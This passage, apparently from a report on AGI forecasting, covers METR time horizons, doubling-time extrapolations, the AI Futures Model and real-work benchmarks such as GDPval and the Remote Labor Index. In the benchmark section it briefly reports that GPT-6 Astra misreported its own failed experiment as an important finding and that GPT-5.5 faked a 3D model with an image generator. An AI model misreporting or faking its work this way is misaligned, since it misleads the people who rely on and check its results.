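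Cotra's median was around 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she thought AI able to automate AI research would be enough, and partly because kinds of training that needed less compute looked more promising. Years ago, developers passed 10²⁴ FLOP in training runs without producing AGI, so the lowest anchor, taken literally, was too low for the methods they had.

The method's great advantage is that its assumptions about inputs are explicit. For example, when spending reaches its limit, growth falls from 1.3 to 0.8 doublings a year, so each tenfold increase takes more than four years instead of two and a half. Someone who expects money to run out sooner can change the limit and see how much that delays the forecast date.

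### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's method measures what AI systems can do, without reference to the brain. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, using a 50% success rate.

METR first collects tasks, most of them in software. The easiest are single steps that take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds, and the hardest include research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours, according to Steve Newman's commentary on the paper, *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, published by Second Thoughts. METR then times people with the relevant expertise doing the tasks. Each AI model attempts each task about eight times, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a summary by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI.

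Finally, METR fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. We can write the curve as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half. For the early Mythos model, with its 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, k is about 0.85 if we take the 50% horizon to be 16 hours. The curve then gives the model a 91% chance on a one-hour task and 24% on a 64-hour task.

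This works only if the time a task takes people is a good guide to how hard it is for AI. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), an article published alongside the paper, reports that the time a task takes people strongly predicts whether a model succeeds at it. METR explains that AI agents usually have the skills for each step but struggle to string many steps together.

In January 2026 METR released a revised set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1, and re-tested 14 models. The table shows five of them and the later Mythos result.

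| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours | Not reliable |

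METR later corrected its modelling, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% drop is about a third of a doubling, so it changes a forecast by a month or two.

### Why the doubling times differ

METR originally estimated a doubling about every seven months, and its January revision left the figure at 196 days for the whole period since 2019. But the revised data give 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The figures differ mostly because progress sped up, so later periods give shorter doubling times.

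The trend also depends on which tasks are used to measure it. With the old task set, the doubling times for the same two recent periods were 165 and 109 days. The new set lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend between them steeper even though the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

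Estimates from short periods are also unstable. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a doubling time of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for the first part of 2025. He concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before. Five months later, METR's revision made the speed-up look much larger. Most estimates since then are close to four months, including Kokotajlo's and Lifland's in April 2026.

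### Why values above 16 hours are unreliable

To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and by early 2026 it had few left. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those, and the times for the other 26 are estimates. When a model completes almost every task, the fitted curve gives only a guess at the 50% point, and a single long task can change the result a great deal. METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, therefore treats measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with that set of tasks.

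The uncertainty is large even below this limit. The upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the estimate, a gap equivalent to about five months of progress at one doubling every four months.

METR published new results, which include much longer tasks, on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

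### From a horizon to a date

Suppose a forecaster decides that AI will be able to replace most desk workers once its 50% horizon reaches 2,000 hours, about one working year. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, the horizon has to grow by a factor of 2,000/16 = 125, which takes log₂ 125 ≈ 7 doublings. If each doubling takes 89 days, the horizon reaches 2,000 hours after 623 days, in late November 2027. If each takes four months, it gets there in 28 months, and if each takes seven months, in just over four years.

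| Target | Doublings needed | 89 days each | 4 months each | 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours), 50% success | 3.4 | January 2027 | Spring 2027 | March 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours), 50% success | 7.0 | Late 2027 | Mid-2028 | Spring 2030 |
| One working year, 80% success | 9.3 | June 2028 | Spring 2029 | August 2031 |

The 80% row starts from the measured value of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the date by 7 to 16 months, depending on the doubling time.

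The starting value of 16 hours is a lower bound. If the true value was 32 hours, every forecast date moves earlier by one doubling time. The 2,000-hour threshold, one working year, is arbitrary, and few employees spend that long on one task without talking to anyone. A forecaster who thinks a working month is enough gets a date more than a year earlier, assuming the four-month doubling time.

We can check the extrapolation against the newer result. Six months after March 2026, when OpenAI released Astra, the 89-day trend gives a horizon of about 67 hours, the four-month trend 45 and the seven-month trend 29. The newer result, a working week of 40 hours, is closest to the four-month figure. The check is rough because METR used different tasks for the two measurements and the earlier value was only a lower bound.

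This calculation doesn't account for chips, electricity or money. But developers kept using more computation during the years the trend covers, so extending it assumes that this growth will continue or that something else will make up for a slowdown. A shortage would lengthen the doubling time, and the chart can't show this in advance.

### Does each doubling get easier?

The doubling time may not be steady. If AI will one day outperform people on tasks of any length, its time horizon has to become infinite, but a horizon that doubles at a steady rate always remains finite. The AI Futures Project therefore thinks the horizon should grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling easier than the last.

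Kokotajlo defends this with a simple model of how people and AI make progress on a task. Suppose a person earns 10 points an hour, while an AI system earns 40 points immediately and then 8 an hour. The person catches up after 20 hours, which is the AI's horizon. If the AI improves to 9 points an hour, the person needs 40 hours, and at 9.5 points the person needs 80. Each doubling of the horizon takes a smaller improvement than the last, and once the AI earns 10 points an hour, the person never catches up.

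A physicist who commented on the group's blog disagreed. He argued that people have finite careers, and that a software engineer spends perhaps ten years programming, so an AI with a ten-year horizon would already be superhuman. Chess programs are far better than any human player, yet their ratings are finite and still rising. He expected ordinary exponential growth to continue well past the human level. Kokotajlo agreed that his straight lines were too simple but said curved ones led to the same conclusion. Kokotajlo also said it was reasonable to assume exponential growth with a lower threshold.

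The disagreement matters because forecasters choose very different thresholds. Kokotajlo now thinks an Automated Coder needs an 80% horizon of one working year, while Lifland's figure in the December 2025 version of the model was about 125 years. With a steady doubling time of four months, the higher threshold delays the date by 28 months. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, starting at four months, the delay is only about eight months, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. Forecasters who expect accelerating growth therefore don't need a precise threshold, but their date depends on being right about the acceleration.

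### Epoch's test for acceleration

Forecasters can more easily test whether progress has already sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined four measures. The first was the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. The second was the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon. Epoch built the other two for the study. One combines mathematics tests, and the other uses WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

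Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest was a straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which becomes infinite on a particular date. A more flexible curve will always fit past data at least as well as a simpler one, so Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted later results. It fitted each curve to the models released up to a certain date, measured how far the curve missed the results of the following six months, then added another data point and repeated the test. It also prepared the data in four ways so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

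Epoch found that three of the four measures had accelerated. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit the data best. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several curves that keep getting steeper predicted nearly as well, so Epoch could not settle on a growth rate. This makes long-range forecasts uncertain, because a single change to a faster straight line looks much like a steepening curve over two years but very different over ten.

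WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and developers have not trained them specifically for such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too few to detect a change reliably.

A more basic problem, raised by Lewis (2026) in *General capability*, is that nobody has a unit of AI capability that represents the same amount everywhere on the scale, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. Going from one hour to two and going from one year to two both count as one doubling of the time horizon, although they may be very different achievements. Whether progress is accelerating therefore depends on the scale. This undermines general claims that AI is improving exponentially, but it is less of a problem for a dated forecast, which only needs the measure to reach a threshold by the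 predicted date.

The ECI has kept rising at a fairly steady rate since the change. The news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) compares Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024 with 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version. Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, the time horizon doubles every 4.3 months at 14 points a year and every 3.7 months at 16.4, both close to METR's recent figures. The agreement is encouraging, but the ECI and the time horizon are both biased towards programming and mathematics.

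### The AI Futures Model

Extending a trend leaves out the possibility that AI changes the trend, which the AI Futures Model is meant to include. The model starts with projections of how much compute and how many human researchers a leading company will have. These determine effective compute, which determines how capable the company's AI is and what share of the company's coding it can do. The automated coding adds to the work of the human staff and speeds up research, which produces better methods. Those methods raise effective compute, and the calculation repeats for the next period.

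In the model, an Automated Coder arrives when effective compute reaches a certain level, which the forecasters have to decide. The share of coding that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling above 100%, because a ceiling of exactly 100% would leave a few tasks for people forever. The model also includes research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead first chose the METR time horizon they thought necessary and converted it into an amount of effective compute. By August they were less satisfied with this method, because they couldn't agree on the right horizon or on whether any finite horizon was enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to estimate the required compute and combined all three.

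The first addition is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the group subtracts 1 and assumes that the remainder grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the uplift in August at 2, the remainder's doubling time at five months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The remainder therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, giving a date of May 2028.

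The uncertain number is today's uplift. An earlier METR study measured 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic employees' answers averaged 4. Kokotajlo's calculation would give May 2029 if it started from 1.2 and September 2027 if it started from 4.

The other addition is revenue. So far, the leading AI developer's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in ECI, which takes about a year. The forecasters extend this relationship and guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. If their guess is ten times too low, the date will be at least a year too early. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on prices and on how many chips a company reserves for customers.

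Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three methods use the same projections of compute and research staff, and Kokotajlo chose the uncertain numbers himself. The group tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, though it admits that unconscious bias is possible and that Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift calculation before setting his.

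The August version also made the feedback slower. A better training method helps only after a company has used it to train a new model, and the earlier version had left out this delay.

A bottleneck can affect this model in several ways. Slower growth in compute reduces effective compute directly and leaves fewer chips for experiments. A shortage of researchers slows the search for better methods until AI can do the researchers' work. The AI Futures Project assumes that growth in compute and staff will slow, which is one reason the model's late dates are spread over many years.

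After METR's November report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues kept the model but discarded every simulated future that did not match the estimated 1.7-fold speed-up. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher among the remaining futures was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, the date moved later. The February date therefore depends on combinations of assumptions that the group had considered unlikely in August. Simpler extrapolations in the same update gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The group is still investigating why the model was wrong.

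### From software tasks to most paid work

All these methods except Cotra's rely heavily on software, but AGI as the Charter defines it has to do most paid work. The time-horizon paper cautiously forecasts that, if its results carry over to real software tasks, AI will be able to automate many month-long ones within five years. People who share the paper's chart often take it to mean that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

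Newman objected to that leap in 2025. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. An employee has to find out what the client wants, remember a conversation from last month and persuade a colleague to help. METR had rated its longer tasks for messiness on a scale from 0 to 16. The average was 3.2, and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Newman added that AI might improve more slowly at other kinds of work, just as wind turbines have fallen in price more slowly than transistors. In that case, we could not work out when AI will catch up just by measuring how far behind it is today.

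In 2025, METR could reply that its results were similar for tidier and messier tasks, but those tasks covered only the lower half of the messiness scale. Its November 2026 tests went further, and the results partly support Newman. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

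The best reply to Newman is evidence that AI has improved quickly at real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often coding agents completed tasks from its researchers' projects without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Fitting METR's kind of curve to those four percentages, with typical lengths of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives a 50% horizon on OpenAI's real tasks of roughly 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling about every five months. If it continued, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours in late 2030, more than two years later than METR's tests imply at four months per doubling. OpenAI warns that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved, so the true rate could be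 faster or slower.

Naam bases his less favourable conclusion on the 80% horizon, which he puts at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for faulty or impossible tasks, and about nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is 33 times shorter than an estimate based on METR's tests and the ECI. The rough fit also shows slow progress at this level, with the 80% horizon rising only from about 13 to 16 minutes between March and October. At that rate, the horizon would take 20 years to reach a working year. But this estimate is too sensitive to small changes in the results to support a date. If agents had completed 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the fitted curve would be steeper, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, and the time needed would fall below eight years.

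If AI's performance on real work stayed 33 times behind its test results but improved just as fast, the delay would be about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. The delay could be far longer if, as Newman worries, AI improves more slowly on real work. OpenAI's comparison covers only seven months at one company, in a job that AI developers know unusually well.

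## How much paid work can agents do, and what holds back the rest?

AI agents, which use software tools to carry out a task in many steps, can now do many well-specified office tasks about as well as an experienced professional, but they still fail most complete freelance projects. Both findings come from tests built from ordinary paid work. These tests measure how far agents are from the Charter's definition of AGI more directly than METR's software tasks do.

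### Tests built from real work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest of these tests. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within them, OpenAI chose 44 occupations with high total wages in which at least 60% of the tasks are digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks, which take an expert about seven hours on average. For 220 of these tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared an AI system's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which.

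In 2025, GDPval graders rated the best model's work as good as or better than the expert's 47.6% of the time. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. A score of about 50% means the model equals the expert, so both newer models are ahead of the experts on this test. OpenAI gave no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). It reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 6.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on an internal follow-up test, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

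Workers in GDPval's 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, roughly 30% of the about $10 trillion in US wages in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures for May 2024. GDPval covers a smaller share than that, because up to 40% of the tasks in an occupation may not be digital. It also leaves out work that depends on unwritten knowledge, conversations with colleagues or a company's own software.

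Agents do far worse on the Remote Labor Index, which the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built from 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers on Upwork. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the projects took the freelancers 28.9 hours on average and range from architecture and animation to audio and data analysis. Three people judge whether a reasonable client would accept each AI result as at least equal to the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. These were mostly cheap ones, worth 1.2% of the total value.

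By July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of the gain probably came from a higher spending limit, which rose from $30 a project to $150 for Fable 5, and from adding a second agent that criticised each draft until the first had fixed it. Scale AI's leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, has no score for GPT-6 Astra or the later versions of Fable, so today's best agents may do better.

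The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Clients spend only about $4 billion a year on Upwork, compared with $10 trillion in wages, though many companies employ people to do the same kinds of work.

OSWorld 2.0 tests a narrower skill, operating ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. The original OSWorld, from 2024, has 369 tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet, and uses scripts to check whether the computer ends up in the right state. The best model completed 12%, compared with 72% for people. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on version 2.0 at about 40 minutes a task, up from 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are OpenAI's own figures, and the times are simulated. Scores on the two versions of OSWorld aren't directly comparable.

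| Test | Source of the tasks | Graders | First result | Latest 2026 result | Share of the economy sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Past work of professionals in 44 occupations | Experts in the same occupation | 47.6% (2025) | 83% (GPT-5.4, March) | Part of the work behind about 30% of US wages |
| Remote Labor Index | Finished freelance projects | Three trained evaluators | 2.5% (2025) | 15.8% (Fable 5, July) | 23 categories of remote freelance work |
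| OSWorld 2.0 | Computer tasks set by researchers | Scripts, in the original version | 12% on the original (2024) | 72.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September) | One skill, so no share of wages |

The gap between 83% on GDPval and 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index comes partly from the instructions. GDPval's task descriptions are detailed, while the Remote Labor Index uses briefs from real clients, who often leave things out, as Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* points out. The work also differs. Many freelance projects end in a video, a building plan or a 3D model, and an agent has to open the file and look at it to judge its quality. When Mazeika and colleagues sorted the early failures, they rated 46% of the agents' results as poor quality and 36% as incomplete, including an eight-second video for a client who wanted eight minutes.

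On the Remote Labor Index, agents' odds of completing a project rose from 1 in 39 to about 1 in 5 in nine months. If the odds keep multiplying at that rate, agents will complete half of the projects by about March 2027 and 90% by the end of 2027. But two results from different set-ups are a poor basis for a trend, and the remaining projects may be harder.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, argue that high scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index wouldn't show that AI can do a whole digital job, because the tasks in both are too self-contained. Epoch AI, where they work, therefore gave models some of its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average. But Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted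 it. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

Hong (2026) tested six models, including the newest two, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard for employees. Good work also often falls short of the passing standard on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a set of 122 professional tasks from 55 sub-industries. The leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scores 77.4% on average but passes only 45.9% of the tasks.

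Automating a task saves an employer little until nobody has to find and fix the mistakes, and then it saves much more. Epoch AI has reached that point with basic charts, which Fable 5.1 usually gets right on the first try. If agents now do many tasks to 65% or 80% of the required standard, then after years of little visible effect, steady progress could automate many of them in a short time.

The Remote Labor Index also casts doubt on using time horizons to predict when AI will do most work. METR's method assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. But in the Center for AI Safety's freelance projects, the success rate stayed flat or rose slightly with the time the freelancer had needed. Agents can finish digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. A time horizon of one working year in software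 would be weak evidence that agents could do an architect's or a sound engineer's job.

### Reliability

A model's 80% horizon is much shorter than its 50% horizon because errors accumulate. Suppose an agent works in ten-minute steps, and in each step it has the same small chance of making a mistake that ruins the task. If it completes half of its 16-hour tasks, which have 96 steps, it must get each step right 99.3% of the time (0.5^(1/96)). At that rate, it will complete 80% of tasks that take about five hours (31 steps) and 99% of tasks that take about 14 minutes.

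Toby Ord proposed this kind of model in 2025 and found that it fit METR's results well. But METR measured an 80% horizon of about three hours for the early Mythos model, shorter than the predicted five. Tasks of the same length probably differ in difficulty, so Mythos fails on some short ones as well.

For 99% success on 16-hour tasks, the agent would need to make fatal mistakes 69 times less often, which is about six halvings. If the error rate halves every four months, in step with the horizon, that takes two years. Karpathy, who used to lead self-driving at Tesla, says that going from 90% to 99% takes about as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%, and that people who watch an impressive demonstration tend to forget how many such steps are left.

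IBTimes UK reports that, in OpenAI's results, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of a set of financial analysts' questions correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard, the model would have a 91% chance of getting any one attempt right. Even at that rate, an analyst would have to decide which answers to check.

But an error ruins a task only if nobody corrects it. If an agent learns to correct nine out of ten of its own fatal mistakes, its horizon becomes ten times longer at every success rate, even if it makes just as many mistakes. Many errors are also tolerable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts to re-examine GPT-5's losing entries in GDPval, and the most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". The experts called about 3% of them catastrophic, a rate that would rule out unsupervised use in medicine but perhaps not in marketing.

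People make mistakes too, and AGI needs to be only as reliable as the people it is compared with. The need for reliability therefore seems more likely to delay AGI by a few doublings than to prevent it.

### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel argued in a 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, that people are useful at work mainly because they learn while doing it. A new employee may be of little help for months, then improves by noticing failures and learning what the boss likes. A language model starts each session with the same abilities as the last. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first mistake and writing instructions for the next, who has never held the instrument. Karpathy agrees that this is a central weakness of current agents, because you can't tell them something and expect them to remember it.

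GDPval offers some evidence for this. Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out where to find data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mostly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Hong and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style and got a cluttered chart, while a human designer produced a simple one. But neither experiment measures learning over months, and neither do the three main tests. An agent that receives every file it needs at the start could score 100% without learning on the job.

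Developers have partial substitutes. An agent can keep notes and read them before each session, and companies train new versions every few months. Whether notes are enough depends on how much of the job can be written down. A tax office can write down most of its rules, but an editor's sense of which stories will work is hard to put into words.

Patel also thinks progress would be very fast once someone solved the problem, because thousands of copies of a model could do different jobs and combine what they learned, which no employee can do. If he is right, existing trends give little indication of how long the missing ability will hold agents back.

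### Work that is hard to check

A model can get better at programming by trying many solutions and keeping those that pass a test, but there is no quick test for a good business strategy. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, separates three kinds of work. On some tasks, an agent can easily check its own results. On others, the developer can check results during training, but the agent can't easily do so while working. The rest are hard for anyone to check. Redwood Research sees a much bigger drop in ability from the first kind to the second than from the second to the third, so agents' ability to check their own work seems to matter most.

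An agent that can run a test after every change doesn't need good judgement at each step, because it can make a poor choice, see the test fail and try something else until its budget runs out. In March 2026 Redwood Research estimated that on easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas, the 50% horizon was already between a month and several years, around 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. The 90% horizon was much shorter, probably hours or days.

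In Redwood Research's own trials, agents' progress depended heavily on the type of task. With some guidance, they completed 3 to 12 months' worth of useful work on two large software projects. On a difficult AI research problem, they made a few days' to just over a week's progress. They had trouble finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue, and spent most of their time on small adjustments. Redwood Research expects this kind of judgement to improve substantially more slowly than agents' other skills.

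Checking is also expensive when people do it. In GDPval, a task takes an expert 404 minutes and reviewing an AI's attempt takes 109. GPT-5 needs about 4.5 minutes, so it is 90 times faster than the expert if nobody looks at the result. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate what happens if the expert reviews every attempt and redoes the ones that aren't good enough. With GPT-5's success rate of 39%, the average time is

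4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes,

which is only 1.12 times faster than working alone. With a success rate below about 28%, using the model would waste time. Even if every attempt succeeded, the review would limit the gain to a factor of 3.6. Larger savings are possible only if the expert checks faster or learns to trust the model without checking.

Companies could use AI to check AI's work, but that doesn't work well yet for complicated projects. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models. The judge then overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate by a factor of 2.9 and Opus 4.8's by a factor of 2.3. In one project, GPT-5.5 was supposed to model a bathroom in 3D but used an image generator to fake a picture of it. To notice the fake, a judge has to open the 3D model and inspect it, and agents are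 still bad at operating 3D modelling software.

GDPval provides the best evidence that agents can improve at work that is hard to verify. Its graders consider style, structure and relevance as well as correctness, and no script can score a slide deck on those qualities. Yet the best result rose by 35 points in about six months. AI companies can pay experts to judge work and then train models on the judgements, although this is slower and more expensive than running a program. Progress may therefore continue in law or design, but more slowly than in software, because the work is harder to verify.

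### Are language models the wrong route?

LeCun thinks language models can't understand the physical world well enough because text contains too little information about it. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models of the time were trained on. He also argues that errors accumulate when a model writes its answer one token at a time, much as they do in the calculation above. He wants researchers to build "world models" instead, which learn to predict what will happen in the world and use those predictions to plan.

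Some of the failures on the Remote Labor Index fit his view. Agents have drawn a house whose design changed from one angle to the next and produced floor plans that didn't match the client's sketch. They do best on projects that consist mostly of text, code or single images.

LeCun's specific predictions have fared less well. In 2022 he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a far more powerful language model would never learn it. Within a year, GPT-4 correctly answered a question about this. Today's models also learn from images and from practice on tasks, so they are no longer purely the systems he was criticising. One correct answer doesn't prove understanding, but the Charter's definition of AGI only requires systems to do better work than people. If language models have a ceiling, scores on these tests should level off well below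 human performance as developers add compute, but so far they have risen quickly.

### Physical work

Workers in construction, transport, manufacturing, repairs, cleaning, food service, farming, security, personal care and hands-on care assistance earn about 30% of US wages, according to a rough calculation from Bureau of Labor Statistics figures. Including doctors, nurses and other clinical staff, whose work is partly physical, raises the share to about 40%. If AGI has to outperform people at "most" work, and "most" means more than half of all wages, a system without a robot body could still qualify, but it would have to outperform people at nearly all the remaining work.

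The definitions of LEAP's AGI and TED-AI exclude physical work. The benchmarks GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also exclude it, so they can't measure progress towards definitions that include it, such as high-level machine intelligence.

Language models are getting better at planning physical work. GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest score, 79, on a preliminary robotics test of understanding, planning and acting in the real world, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). But planning how to change a pipe under a sink is easier than doing it. Nobody has a record of human hand movements comparable to the text on the internet, so robot developers have to collect much of their training data themselves.

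Robots also take time to build. About 67 million people in the United States work in the physical occupations listed above, not counting clinical staff. Factories around the world installed about 540,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. At that rate, building one robot for each of these workers would take more than 120 years, or seven if production doubled every year. The build time affects how soon robots could be widely used, but a definition of AGI based on ability requires only a few robots that can do every job.

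### Ability and use

Many companies use AI, but fewer have changed how they work because of it. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Across all US firms, the share using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census data cited by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in August 2026.

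More activity doesn't always lead to more output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise correspondingly, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. The other steps in producing a release could explain why releases rose so much less than coding. For example, if coding makes up 36% of the work behind a release and becomes 2.8 times faster, while design, testing and approval take as long as before, a team can release only 1.3 times as often. Even with instant coding, the team could release only about 1.6 times as often.

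The effects are easier to see in freelance work, where clients can stop ordering work without dismissing anyone. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. Writing projects had fallen by 32% in 2025. These declines are larger than the success rates on the Remote Labor Index would suggest. One likely reason is that clients with small jobs may accept work below professional standards, especially if it costs almost nothing. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, emphasizes the larger budgets and longer hours of AI-related projects, which suits both companies' commercial interests.

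In August 2026, the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they saw no widespread displacement of workers.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI's full effects to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing methods, developing useful products and adopting them. Each stage has its own pace, and adoption can't go faster than people and organisations can change. Their main historical example is electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and took about 40 years to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers to make good use of electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be even slower in medicine and other dangerous fields, because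 nobody should trust a system there before it has a long record of safe use.

Their argument is convincing for AI as a tool, but it weakens as AI gets closer to the Charter's definition. Factories had to change to use the electric motor, but a system that can read a company's messages, ask questions and use its existing software would adapt to the company, much as a new employee does. Patel made this point in a later essay in 2025, calling slow diffusion an excuse for missing abilities. He argued that firms hire people all the time despite the risk of a bad hire, and that an AI worker would be easier to try out. If he is right, low adoption in 2026 is partly evidence that agents aren't yet good enough. AI also reaches customers through computers and phones they already have, so it needs no new wiring, and new companies can organise around it from the start. Laws and professional licences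 would still hold it back in some occupations, however capable it became.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a good case that, in at least part of the economy, some abilities can develop only through use. Developers don't find out what goes wrong in a hospital, for example, until the hospital uses their system. In such fields, slow adoption delays the abilities themselves as well as their economic effects.

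Elsewhere, slow adoption delays AGI only if the definition requires actual use. LEAP's definition requires AGI to be commercially available, so a company could delay it by keeping its best model to itself, but customers' hesitation to buy would not. Slow adoption could still affect when LEAP's panelists agree that AGI exists, if they look for its effects in the economy. It does not directly affect TED-AI or the AI Futures Project's two research milestones, which AI companies could reach while most offices still worked much as they do now.

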